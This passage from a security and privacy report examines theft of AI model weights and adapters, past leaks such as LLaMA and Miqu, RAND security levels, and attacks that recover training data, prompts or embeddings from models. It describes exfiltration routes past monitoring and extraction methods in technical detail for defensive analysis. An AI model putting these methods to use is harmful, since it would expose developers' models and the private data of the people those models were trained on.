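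The compressed trillion-parameter model would fit on one server with eight cards. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per card, the server would cost about $12,000 a month. A criminal group could afford that, or could run the model on someone else's cloud account with logins like those attackers collected through LiteLLM. Serving thousands of users at once would take many more cards. Someone who can't run a stolen model can still sell the file or post it online.

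Moving the weights out of the developer's network may be harder than running them. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic describes limiting the rate at which data can leave sensitive parts of its network, so that taking its "multi-terabyte" weights would be slower and more conspicuous. Transferring 2 TB takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and over 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. A thief could cut the time to a quarter by first compressing the weights to four bits, but they would have to do this inside the network, where monitoring might detect it.

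### When only part of a model leaks

Compression works by rounding. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the steps of 0.1 from −0.8 to 0.7. Weights of 0.63, −0.41 and 0.07 then become 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1. If the layer multiplies them by inputs of 2, 1 and 1 and adds the results, the original weights give 0.92 and the rounded ones 0.90. Each weight is slightly off, but over thousands of weights many of the errors cancel out. A compressed copy therefore still works, though usually a little worse than the original, and a thief could use it in nearly all the ways described above. Its gradients only approximate the original's. The copy would probably also fail the ranking test for identifying leaked weights, which works only on exact copies.

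By contrast, a last layer is of little use without the rest of the model, unless the other layers are already public.

An adapter falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the thief can get the model it modifies. A common type changes a matrix W in the original model to

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that fine-tuning has learned. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million entries. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, they have 262,144 between them, or 0.4% as many. Adding such a pair to two matrices in every layer of Llama 3 70B creates an adapter of 84 MB, compared with 141 GB for the model itself. At the reduced speed that would hold up a 2 TB theft for 18 days, the adapter would be gone in just over a minute.

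If W belongs to a public model, the thief can download it, add the change and have a complete copy of the company's private model.

Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* shows how adapters could leak from Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running models. Unit 42, the security company's research team, found two flaws. One was that training jobs ran under an account with far more permissions than they needed. Someone allowed to start a job could use that account to read and export data from storage they shouldn't have been able to reach.

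The other flaw let an attacker use one model to steal others. The researchers altered a model to carry their own code and deployed it in a test project, where they could then copy every other model deployed in that project. The account they used had read-only access, which was enough to copy the models. They suggest that an attacker could upload such an altered model to a public repository and wait for a company's staff to install it.

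Researchers at Palo Alto Networks copied a fine-tuned language model's adapter files from storage in Vertex AI, even though the export button for that model was disabled. The company warns that attackers could use stolen adapters to replicate a company's fine-tuning. This would work if the base model is public but not if only Google holds it, although the adapter might still reveal something about the data used for fine-tuning. The researchers copied only models in their own test project, and Google has since fixed the two flaws involved.

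### What followed three leaks of weights

In October 2022 NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction and generating pictures, announced that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories. The stolen files, which soon spread through file-sharing networks, included the weights of its image generator. NovelAI had made the generator by training the public model Stable Diffusion further on anime-style pictures. Because the underlying design was public, hobbyists could quickly run the stolen model at home with free software written for Stable Diffusion.

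They also merged it with other models. Two models with the same architecture can be merged by averaging their matching weights, which tends to work when both descend from the same original. Many of the anime-style models that hobbyists shared over the following months probably contained some of NovelAI's weights. The company still stayed in business and released newer models.

The LLaMA weights seem to have leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already passed the files on. That March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop by compressing its weights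 to four bits each. In the same month, researchers at Stanford University showed that fine-tuning the smallest model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $600, made it behave much like a commercial chatbot. They didn't need a leaked copy, but anyone who had one could try the same thing.

In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak, warning that people could use the model for fraud, spam and other abuse. It is hard to tell how much such abuse occurred, because Meta receives no usage records from private copies. A month later Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use.

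In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu, in compressed form only, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold through its interface. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He suggested that the anonymous user credit Mistral and did not demand the model's removal. Hobbyists converted the files back to 16 bits, which makes further training easier but does not restore the lost precision, and published fine-tuned and merged versions.

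RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and cites LLaMA and Miqu. Both leaks apparently came from people who had received the weights legitimately, so protection against outside hackers wouldn't have prevented them.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's study sorts attackers by skill and resources, and defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff.

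| Level | Attackers a system can probably withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
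| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, including some measures that are not yet feasible |

In a press summary, RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These odds assume a typical technology company with level-one protection, and they would be lower against a company at level three. They are also rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. RAND says its levels are not a formal standard, so deciding which level a company meets takes some judgement.

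On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below Rand's security level three (SL-3), which Protothema's account attributes to two people familiar with the matter. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what they need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

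Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

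The case against Anthropic is stronger because its own documents support it. The February risk report says that its protections are meant to stop most attackers not backed by a state. That aim excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level three covers insiders, so by its own description Anthropic falls somewhat short of that level. (Anthropic's ASL-3 standard belongs to the company's own separate scale.) Gupta reports that in August 2026 the company again acknowledged these gaps and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

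The evidence for OpenAI is the Financial Times' sources and Rosen's assessment. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading developers are between levels two and three. That is consistent with the rating, but it is only a personal estimate.

Anthropic had begun tightening its security before the report came out. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

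Going beyond level three would slow research. Rosen said it would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access. Companies that compete to release models quickly have a commercial reason to put this off.

### Open models as an alternative to theft

Stealing a closed model makes less sense if a thief can download one that is nearly as good. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost. A criminal can use a model like this without an account or logs. Any open model also lets its user compute exact gradients and retrain it.

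Stealing the best closed model would therefore give the thief a better model than anyone can download. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. That is a long time for a competitor, since he also says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The lead matters much less to someone who wants help writing scam emails.

An open model is a poor substitute for a service's own parameters when attacking that service, because its gradients are those of a different model. It also lacks anything the company's model learned from fine-tuning on private material. Some of the most capable models may not be available to the public. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although US officials said the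 risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Stealing a model capable of such discoveries could give a thief abilities that no open model has.

In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. A government that stole a model could also keep it secret. The three leaks described above became known because someone posted the files, so the fact that no one has posted OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights is only weak evidence that those weights are safe.

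A stolen model provides only a temporary lead. Meta released Llama 2 less than five months after LLaMA leaked, and if Amodei's estimate holds, open models would catch up with a model stolen today within about a year. A thief has to use the copy quickly to benefit from that lead, but can use it to attack the service until the provider replaces the model.

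## How leaked model data can expose people

An attacker with a copy of a model can use it to learn about the people whose text it was trained on. They may be able to tell whether a particular document was in the training data, or recover parts of that data word for word. Stored predictions can also reveal what a user typed or uploaded. These methods require different files, and some work much better than others.

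### Testing for a text in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a text the attacker already has was in a model's training data, and the answer can be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that doctors use for one disease, where anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train the model also learns that the patient has the disease. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that checks which of its customers are also in a competitor's data. If a chatbot service trains on its chats, an employer with a copy of a worker's complaint letter might find out that the worker had pasted it into the chatbot.

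Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, but a low loss alone is weak evidence because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.6 on a standard licence agreement and 2.4 on a personal email, while a similar model that trained on neither has losses of 0.6 and 3.1. The email is the better candidate for training text because its loss is lower in the first model, whereas the licence is equally predictable for both.

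Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models to make this kind of comparison. The attacker trains several models on similar data to imitate the target, so they know which records each model trained on. They collect the shadow models' predictions, label each prediction "in" or "out", and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They apply the classifier to the target's predictions.

The first attacks targeted models that sort records into categories, and tried to tell whether a given record was in the training data. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy on a set of Texas hospital records was over 70%. The attack on Google's models still reached 90% when the researchers had no real data and used made-up records to train their shadow models, which imitate the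 target.

A later method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), treats each text separately. It compares the target model's score for the text with the scores from shadow models trained with and without it, then determines which group the target's score fits better. This takes hundreds of shadow models, so researchers long tested it only on small models.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference at a larger scale by training over 4,000 language models with between 10 million and one billion parameters. They measured success by the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text that was not in it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For models that went through their training data once, as is common, the result ranged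 from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier targets, and the result for the billion-parameter model was only 0.553.

Texts were easier to detect when the model had trained on them more than once. Detection scored 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model after one pass through a dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Texts that came late in training were also easier to detect, and long texts often were too. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 imitations of the target model for each test. A real attacker could hardly afford to do that for a commercial model, and cheaper methods probably do worse on models of this kind.

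### Fine-tuned models

Developers fine-tune on much smaller datasets than they use for pretraining and often go through them several times, which makes fine-tuned models far more exposed to membership inference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that requires no shadow models, only the tuned model and the public model it came from. The attack runs the candidate text through both and compares the probabilities they give to the tokens that the tuned model fails to predict, because tuning on a text raises the probabilities of its tokens even where the model still guesses wrong.

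The score is P/N, where P is the sum of the increases in log-probability at those tokens and N is the sum of the decreases. If a text has four such tokens and their log-probabilities changed by +0.8, +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3, then P is 1.6, N is 0.2 and the score is 8. Changes of +0.3, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 would give a score of about 0.7, which suggests the text was not in the data.

Ilić and colleagues tuned Llama-2 7B on 10,000 short pieces of news text, then tested whether they could identify which texts had been used. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused texts, they identified 99.0% of the used ones when tuning changed all of the model's parameters, but only 17.6% when it trained an adapter. The relative difference was larger for GPT-2, a much smaller model, at 82.6% against 1.5%. They tried only one size of adapter, so a larger one might leak more.

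Stolen weights are the most useful files for testing whether a document was in a model's training set, because an attacker can use them to compute the loss on any text, which most public interfaces no longer allow. A serving log contains probabilities only for text that passed through the service, so an attacker can't use it to test a new document. A training log that records a loss for each named document makes inference unnecessary, because it already lists the training set.

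### When members are rare

Researchers often test these methods on sets where half the texts are members. Real attackers usually face a large pile of documents, few of which were in the training data. If π is the share of members in the pile, T the share of members that the test finds and F the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged texts that really are members is

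πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 emails and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. At the adapter's rates, the test correctly flags 176 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 990 (1%) of the other 99,000. Only 176 of the 1,166 flagged emails, or 15%, were in the training data. The table gives the same calculation for the other rates that Ilić and colleagues measured on Llama-2 7B.

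| What the tuning changed | Non-members flagged | Members found | Flagged texts that are members, if half of all texts are | If 1% of all texts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1% | 99.0% | 99% | 50% |
| All parameters | 0.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| Adapter | 1% | 17.6% | 95% | 15% |
| Adapter | 0.1% | 4.3% | 98% | 30% |

In practice the attacker doesn't know F either. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) set their thresholds using only shadow models, as an outsider would have to. On image classifiers trained with the usual measures against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), they aimed to flag 0.001% of non-members but flagged 0.033% on average. When 1% of the images were members, about 67% of the flagged images were members on average, but this varied greatly from model to model.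 They conclude that anyone whose record the test flags has considerable plausible deniability.

Someone with the weights could try to measure F by running the test on text written after the model's training ended. Hayes and colleagues warn against this because newer text differs from older text in other ways, which distorts the results. Even an imperfect list can do harm. If 15% of the flagged emails are members, then members are 15 times as common on the list as in the original pile, and an attacker can investigate each email by other means.

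Attackers can also use a model to guess facts about people who were never in its training data. Wu and colleagues call this attribute inference and cite a study that predicted patients' genotypes from partial medical records, using a model trained on similar records. Shokri and colleagues argue that developers cannot prevent this, because any useful medical model captures correlations that hold for the whole population. A published study reporting the same correlations would expose people in the same way.

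### Recovering training text from the weights

Extraction can reveal text an attacker has never seen, whereas membership inference only confirms something the attacker already suspects. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some containing people's contact details. Zhao and colleagues note that uniquely formatted items such as email addresses and phone numbers are especially vulnerable, even when a model memorises little of its data overall.

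Researchers need a way to tell a memorised passage from a chance match. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the accepted minimum length for a memorised passage as 50 consecutive tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases or may come from the prompt.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to 200 books and 14 models. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would write exactly the next 50, which is the product of those 50 tokens' probabilities. A passage has a 0.5% chance if each token has a probability of 90%, but less than one in a thousand trillion if each has a probability of 50%. They counted a passage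 as memorised if its chance was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two books was in passages that each model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
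| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a nearly perfect copy of the whole of *Harry Potter* by prompting it with the book's first few words. But the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the book came from.

The researchers checked their results by running the same test on Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The only memorised text they found from one book was widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. They also found no sign that Llama models had memorised books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotes.

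These results only partly apply to private people. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet, which probably helped the model memorise it, whereas someone's email to a landlord may appear in the training data once. Contact details fall in between. A phone number is an unusual string, but if it is in the signature on hundreds of forum posts, the model is trained on it hundreds of times.

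Cooper and colleagues also had the books to compare with the models' output. A thief looking for unknown personal details would have to generate a lot of text and work out which parts are real. Ilić and colleagues point out that a good membership test could separate the real parts from the rest. But an attacker may not be able to extract a member even after identifying it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts their test flagged most strongly, of which 713 were members, and calculated how hard each would be to extract. Even the easiest member would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

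### A disputed claim about fine-tuning

Briefly training a chatbot further can make it produce text it would otherwise withhold, as researchers showed in 2024 with newspaper articles and ChatGPT. Someone who stole the model's weights could do this without the developer's permission. The amount of text this brings out is disputed. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claimed that tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

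Cooper considers the paper's method of measuring memorisation invalid. He wrote his critique partly because people planning copyright lawsuits had asked him about the paper. The researchers split each book into excerpts of a few hundred words, asked GPT-4o for a detailed summary of each one and had the tuned model write 100 versions from each summary. A book with 300 excerpts produced 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. The researchers counted any five consecutive words that matched the book anywhere as memorised, excluding stretches that also appeared in the prompt.

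A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily match by coincidence, and the summaries could have led the model towards the original wording. The paper also lacked a check like the one Cooper and colleagues had run on Phi 4 and on new books. Cooper accepts some of the paper's other results, including matching passages hundreds of words long, and thinks that tuning could well bring out large amounts of memorised text. His objections would also apply to a claim that a leaked model contains someone's chats. A five-word match would be weak evidence, but a 50-token match with a private message that was never online would be hard to explain unless the model had memorised it.

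### Recovering fine-tuning data

A large model can't store all of its original training data, but tuning data is much smaller. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 TB, with tuning datasets that may be smaller than 1 GB. The researchers tried to work out what data a developer had tuned a model on, using the model's weights from before and after tuning.

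One method subtracts a model's weights before tuning from its weights after tuning to find the direction in which they changed. It then searches public documents for a set that would move the original weights in the same direction. Suppose a model has only two weights, and tuning changed them by +2 and −1. If training on document A would change them by +1 and −0.5, its match score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5. If training on document B would change them by −1 and +1, its score is −3, so the search would pick A.

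Morris and colleagues tested the documents they had selected by training new models on them. A model that sorts news stories into four topics reached 65% accuracy when trained on random Wikipedia documents, 80% on the selected documents and 88% on the real tuning data. But the selected documents shared no text with the real data. In a second experiment, on tuning with web pages, they were barely closer in content to the real data than random documents were. This method could therefore help a competitor copy the effects of a company's tuning, but it wouldn't reveal what any customer wrote.

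*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that open models readily repeat their alignment data, the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, reason and behave safely. Training a base model on the recovered examples restored a meaningful part of the finished model's performance. The study looked for matches in meaning as well as in wording, which suits its purpose of finding useful training examples but is weaker evidence that a model has stored one person's exact words.

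Whether these examples expose anyone depends on who wrote them. Material from paid specialists may be commercially sensitive, while users' chats could contain personal details. Barbero and colleagues say that distilling a model may amount to training indirectly on its original dataset. A person's text could therefore end up in models made by companies that never had access to it.

### Working back to a user's words

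Stored predictions can also reveal the text that produced them, because a model's probabilities for the next token depend on everything in the prompt. In 2023, Morris and other researchers at Cornell trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities, using many examples of both. Given the full set of probabilities for a single token, it recovered 27% of the hidden prompts given to a version of Llama 2 word for word.

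A 2025 follow-up by Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used the probabilities from several steps of the reply. They compressed each full set of probabilities without loss, using the rank argument described earlier. In one test, their method raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

To reconstruct a user's prompt from leaked probabilities, a thief needs probabilities for much of the model's vocabulary, plus either the model itself or many examples of its inputs and outputs. Logs rarely keep that many probabilities, and they usually contain the prompt itself, making reconstruction unnecessary. The danger is greatest when a company has deleted or redacted users' text but kept the probabilities for its own statistics.

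Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent passages in a vector database, are a more likely source because many services, including Lilli, keep them in bulk. Another 2023 study by Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. The software embeds the guess, compares the result with the stored embedding, corrects the guess and repeats. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as patients' full names from clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover because the embedding stays the same length as the text grows.

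An attacker needs the same embedding model to check guesses about the original text. Many companies use commercial models that anyone can buy access to, so the right model is often easy to get. Companies should therefore protect a database of embeddings about as carefully as the documents it came from.

### What a one-word answer reveals about a picture

In *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), Apple researchers studied how much information about a picture remains in a model's answer to a question about it. They gave three models that accept images a picture and a question such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?", and told them to reply in one word. They recorded the logits for that word and trained simple classifiers on them to predict other facts about the picture.

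One experiment used ordinary photographs, about half of which showed a person. The questions were about other things in the pictures, such as a bicycle. The table shows how often the classifiers correctly judged whether a photograph showed a person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Numbers available | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for "Yes" and "No" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
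| About 70 to 80 logits | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| Several hundred logits | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Several hundred, but only each answer's top 20 visible | 58% | 62% | 58% |
| The model's internal numbers | 94% | 94% | 93% |

The two logits that decide the answer revealed nothing, while several hundred logits revealed almost as much as the model's internal numbers. Of the sets tested, the top 20 logits are closest to what public interfaces and logs typically contain, and with those the classifiers did only a little better than guessing. In separate tests with drawings of coloured shapes, the classifiers could also often predict a shape's size or material when the question hadn't mentioned it.

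To train such classifiers, an attacker would need labelled pictures and the model's logits for each one. Results levelled off at around 5,000 examples, but 100 were enough to beat guessing. The attacker would also have to decide in advance what to look for, and the method can't reconstruct the picture or identify the person in it. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test sensitive characteristics such as race, and suggest that future studies should.

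The last row of the table matters for services that save intermediate numbers to disk. The model calculates these numbers from the ones Fedzechkina and colleagues examined, so the saved numbers probably contain similar information.

### Why tuning on customers' chats is riskiest

These risks are highest for a chatbot that a company has tuned on its own customers' conversations. The dataset is small, and training usually goes through it several times. The original model is often public, so an attacker can download it and compare it with the tuned version. The conversations are also private, so an attacker who finds them in the model learns something they couldn't have found online.

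An adapter file can be much larger than the text used to tune it. Ilić and colleagues tuned on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 5 MB at four bytes per token. The adapter for Llama 3 70B described earlier takes up 84 MB. An adapter of that size could hold all of that text, but this doesn't prove that adapters store their training text.

An adapter exposes less about its training data than a fully tuned model does, but its small size makes it much easier to steal. A company that protects its adapters less carefully because they are small would lose much of the privacy benefit.

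Conversations also contain repetition that books and news articles don't. A customer who contacts a support chatbot 30 times may give the same name, address and account number each time. Those details then appear 30 times in each pass through the tuning data, even though every conversation is different.

### Protecting the training data

Differential privacy is the only defence with a mathematical guarantee. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any single example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. The usual method limits how far each example can move the parameters, then adds random noise to every update. The guarantee applies to the weights, so it still holds after someone steals them.

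Differential privacy also limits every membership test. The share of members a test finds can't exceed e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus a tiny allowance in practice. With ε = 1, a test that flags 1% of non-members finds at most 2.7% of members, compared with 99.0% for the fully tuned Llama-2. In the example of 100,000 emails, it would flag at most 27 members along with 990 non-members.

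According to Jebreel and Sánchez, the guarantee is meaningful only if ε is about 1 or less. They also say that few companies use the method because the noise makes models less accurate and the calculations slow training. A developer also has to decide what counts as one example. If each conversation counts as one, a customer with 200 conversations gets a far weaker guarantee, because the limit becomes e^(200ε). Protecting the customer means treating all 200 as one example, which usually requires more noise.

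Ordinary measures against overfitting have much smaller drawbacks. When Jebreel and Sánchez combined several of them in an image classifier, the share of training examples that the LiRA attack identified at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they started from a model already trained on other images, the share fell to 0.5% and the classifier also became more accurate. Ilić and colleagues tested a larger version of GPT-2 and identified 54% of training examples at a 1% false-alarm rate after one pass through the data, and 90% after three. Stopping training early helps, but it doesn't guarantee any particular person's privacy.

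Deduplication means removing repeated passages before training. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. A 2022 study by Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. But deduplication does not help with a text that appears only once, and if training makes three passes through a deduplicated dataset, the model still processes every text three times. Deduplication also usually misses an address that a customer repeats in 30 different conversations, so developers would have to remove personal details separately.

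### Keeping logs for less time

A service that deletes its logs quickly exposes less in a breach. If a company receives as many prompts as Lilli and deletes them after a month, it never holds more than about half a million, compared with 18 million if it keeps them for three years. But even a short period can cover many people, as DeepSeek's exposed database did with less than four weeks of entries.

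Probabilities, embeddings and any saved intermediate numbers need the same deletion date as the text they were calculated from. Recording only the top few probabilities also makes it harder to recover prompts or to make the kind of guesses about pictures that Fedzechkina and colleagues made.

Deleting chat logs doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. If a company tunes its chatbot on January's conversations and deletes them in February, any copy of the tuned weights may still contain parts of them. The company can retrain the model without a particular customer's data, but it can't change a copy that someone has already stolen.

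## How the harm differs from a leak of user data

A leak of user data harms the people in the records, whom the company can usually identify, while a leak of model data mainly harms the company that built the model. A model leak can also harm other people if the files contain memorised text about them or a thief uses the stolen model against them. Those people are much harder to identify, and many may never have used the service.

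### The two harms compared

The table separates design, parameters and prediction records because a thief can do very different things with each.

| | User data | Design | Parameters | Prediction records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt first? | The people in the records | The developer | The developer | The developer, and users if the records contain their text |
| Can anyone name the victims? | Usually, from the account list | Yes, one company | The developer, but hardly anyone else | Often, if the records link to accounts |
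| How soon does the damage come? | Within hours for passwords, sometimes years for secrets | Months, when a rival trains a model | Days for attacks on the service, longer for lost sales | Weeks or more, after someone trains a copy |
| Can the company undo it? | Passwords yes, personal facts no | No | No | No |
| Are people outside the service at risk? | Those whom users mention | Hardly | Yes, if the model can do more harm than public ones | Slightly, through an imitation |

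A developer has more reason to prevent its own losses than other people's. Suppose a security measure costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a leak by five percentage points. If a leak would cost the developer $10 million and everyone else $40 million, the measure saves the developer $500,000 a year on average and everyone else $2 million. The measure is worth its price overall, but the developer would lose money on it. A leaked design does outsiders almost no harm, so the developer's own interest is a fairly good guide to how well it should protect the design, but not to how well it should protect chats or a model that could do serious harm if misused.

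After a chat leak, the company can email the people on its account list and tell them what to watch for. Nobody can make a similar list of the people affected by a stolen model. Even an attacker with the weights can only estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. If a thief later uses the model to defraud people, they will have had no warning and probably couldn't trace the fraud to the theft.

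A leak of user data usually causes harm sooner than a leak of model data, though there are exceptions. In 2018 an intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The extortion began only in 2020, when someone demanded money from the company and then from individual patients, threatening to publish their therapy notes. Many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist, so a stolen chat log could lead to the same kind of blackmail.

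Nobody can recall leaked model data or user data once it has spread, but model data loses its value faster, as LLaMA's did once Llama 2 came out. Hardly anyone would want stolen weights ten years after a breach, but a diagnosis or a family secret in a stolen chat could still hurt the person who wrote it and may stay sensitive for the rest of their life.

Anyone can already download capable models, so the theft of a model adds much risk for outsiders only if it is a developer's strongest unreleased one. This is the only way a leak of model data could be far worse than any leak of chats, and it applies to very few companies.

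### A worked breach

Suppose an invented insurer, Brackwater, runs a support chatbot for customers in Ireland and France. It built the chatbot on Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and trained an 84 MB adapter on 20,000 old customer conversations. An intruder gets in through a database flaw like the one in Lilli and copies four tables.

The first table holds the past year's 300,000 conversations with 40,000 customers. The second holds the model configuration, including the system prompt, the name of the base model and a key that lets the chatbot search insurance claims. The third holds the adapter. The fourth holds the five most likely tokens logged at each step of every reply, with their probabilities.

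| Stolen table | Who is harmed | What Brackwater can reset | What it cannot | Would retraining or retiring the model help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 40,000 customers and people they mention | Passwords, and card numbers typed into chats | Facts about health, homes and claims | No |
| Model configuration | Brackwater | The search key, the prompt and any rules in it | Rivals' knowledge of how it built the chatbot | Only by making the information out of date |
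| Adapter | Brackwater, and customers whose chats trained it | Nothing in the copied file | The copy and any text it memorised | Yes for the live chatbot, no for the copy |
| Logged probabilities | Mostly the same customers | Nothing | The wording of past replies | No |

The chats do the most harm. A customer who reported a burglary may have given an address, a list of valuables and the dates of the next holiday. Brackwater can reset passwords and warn customers that a caller who quotes their claim number may be a fraudster, but it can't change what the thief has read. A claim may also name a neighbour or witness who has no account, and Brackwater might have trouble reaching that person.

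The configuration is the easiest to deal with. Brackwater can replace the search key in minutes and rewrite the prompt the same day. If the prompt had a rule approving claims under €500 without photographs, someone could use it to commit fraud, so Brackwater should change the rule as well as its wording. Because the flaw might also have let the intruder write to the database, staff should compare every prompt with a copy saved before the break-in. Rivals may learn which base model Brackwater uses, but this hardly matters when the model is public.

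The adapter is harder to deal with because, combined with the public model, it gives the thief a copy of Brackwater's chatbot that changing passwords won't affect. It may also contain text from people who aren't in the stolen chats. Suppose the 20,000 training conversations came from 9,000 customers, and Brackwater has deleted the chats of the 3,000 who have since left. A list of victims based on the chat table would miss all 3,000. Brackwater can find them only if it kept a record of which conversations it trained on.

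Some of the attacks that the thief worked out on the copy would stop working on the live chatbot if Brackwater retrained the adapter. If Brackwater also removes names, addresses and claim numbers from the new training data, a future thief will find less personal data in the new adapter. Retiring the chatbot would also stop attacks on the live service.

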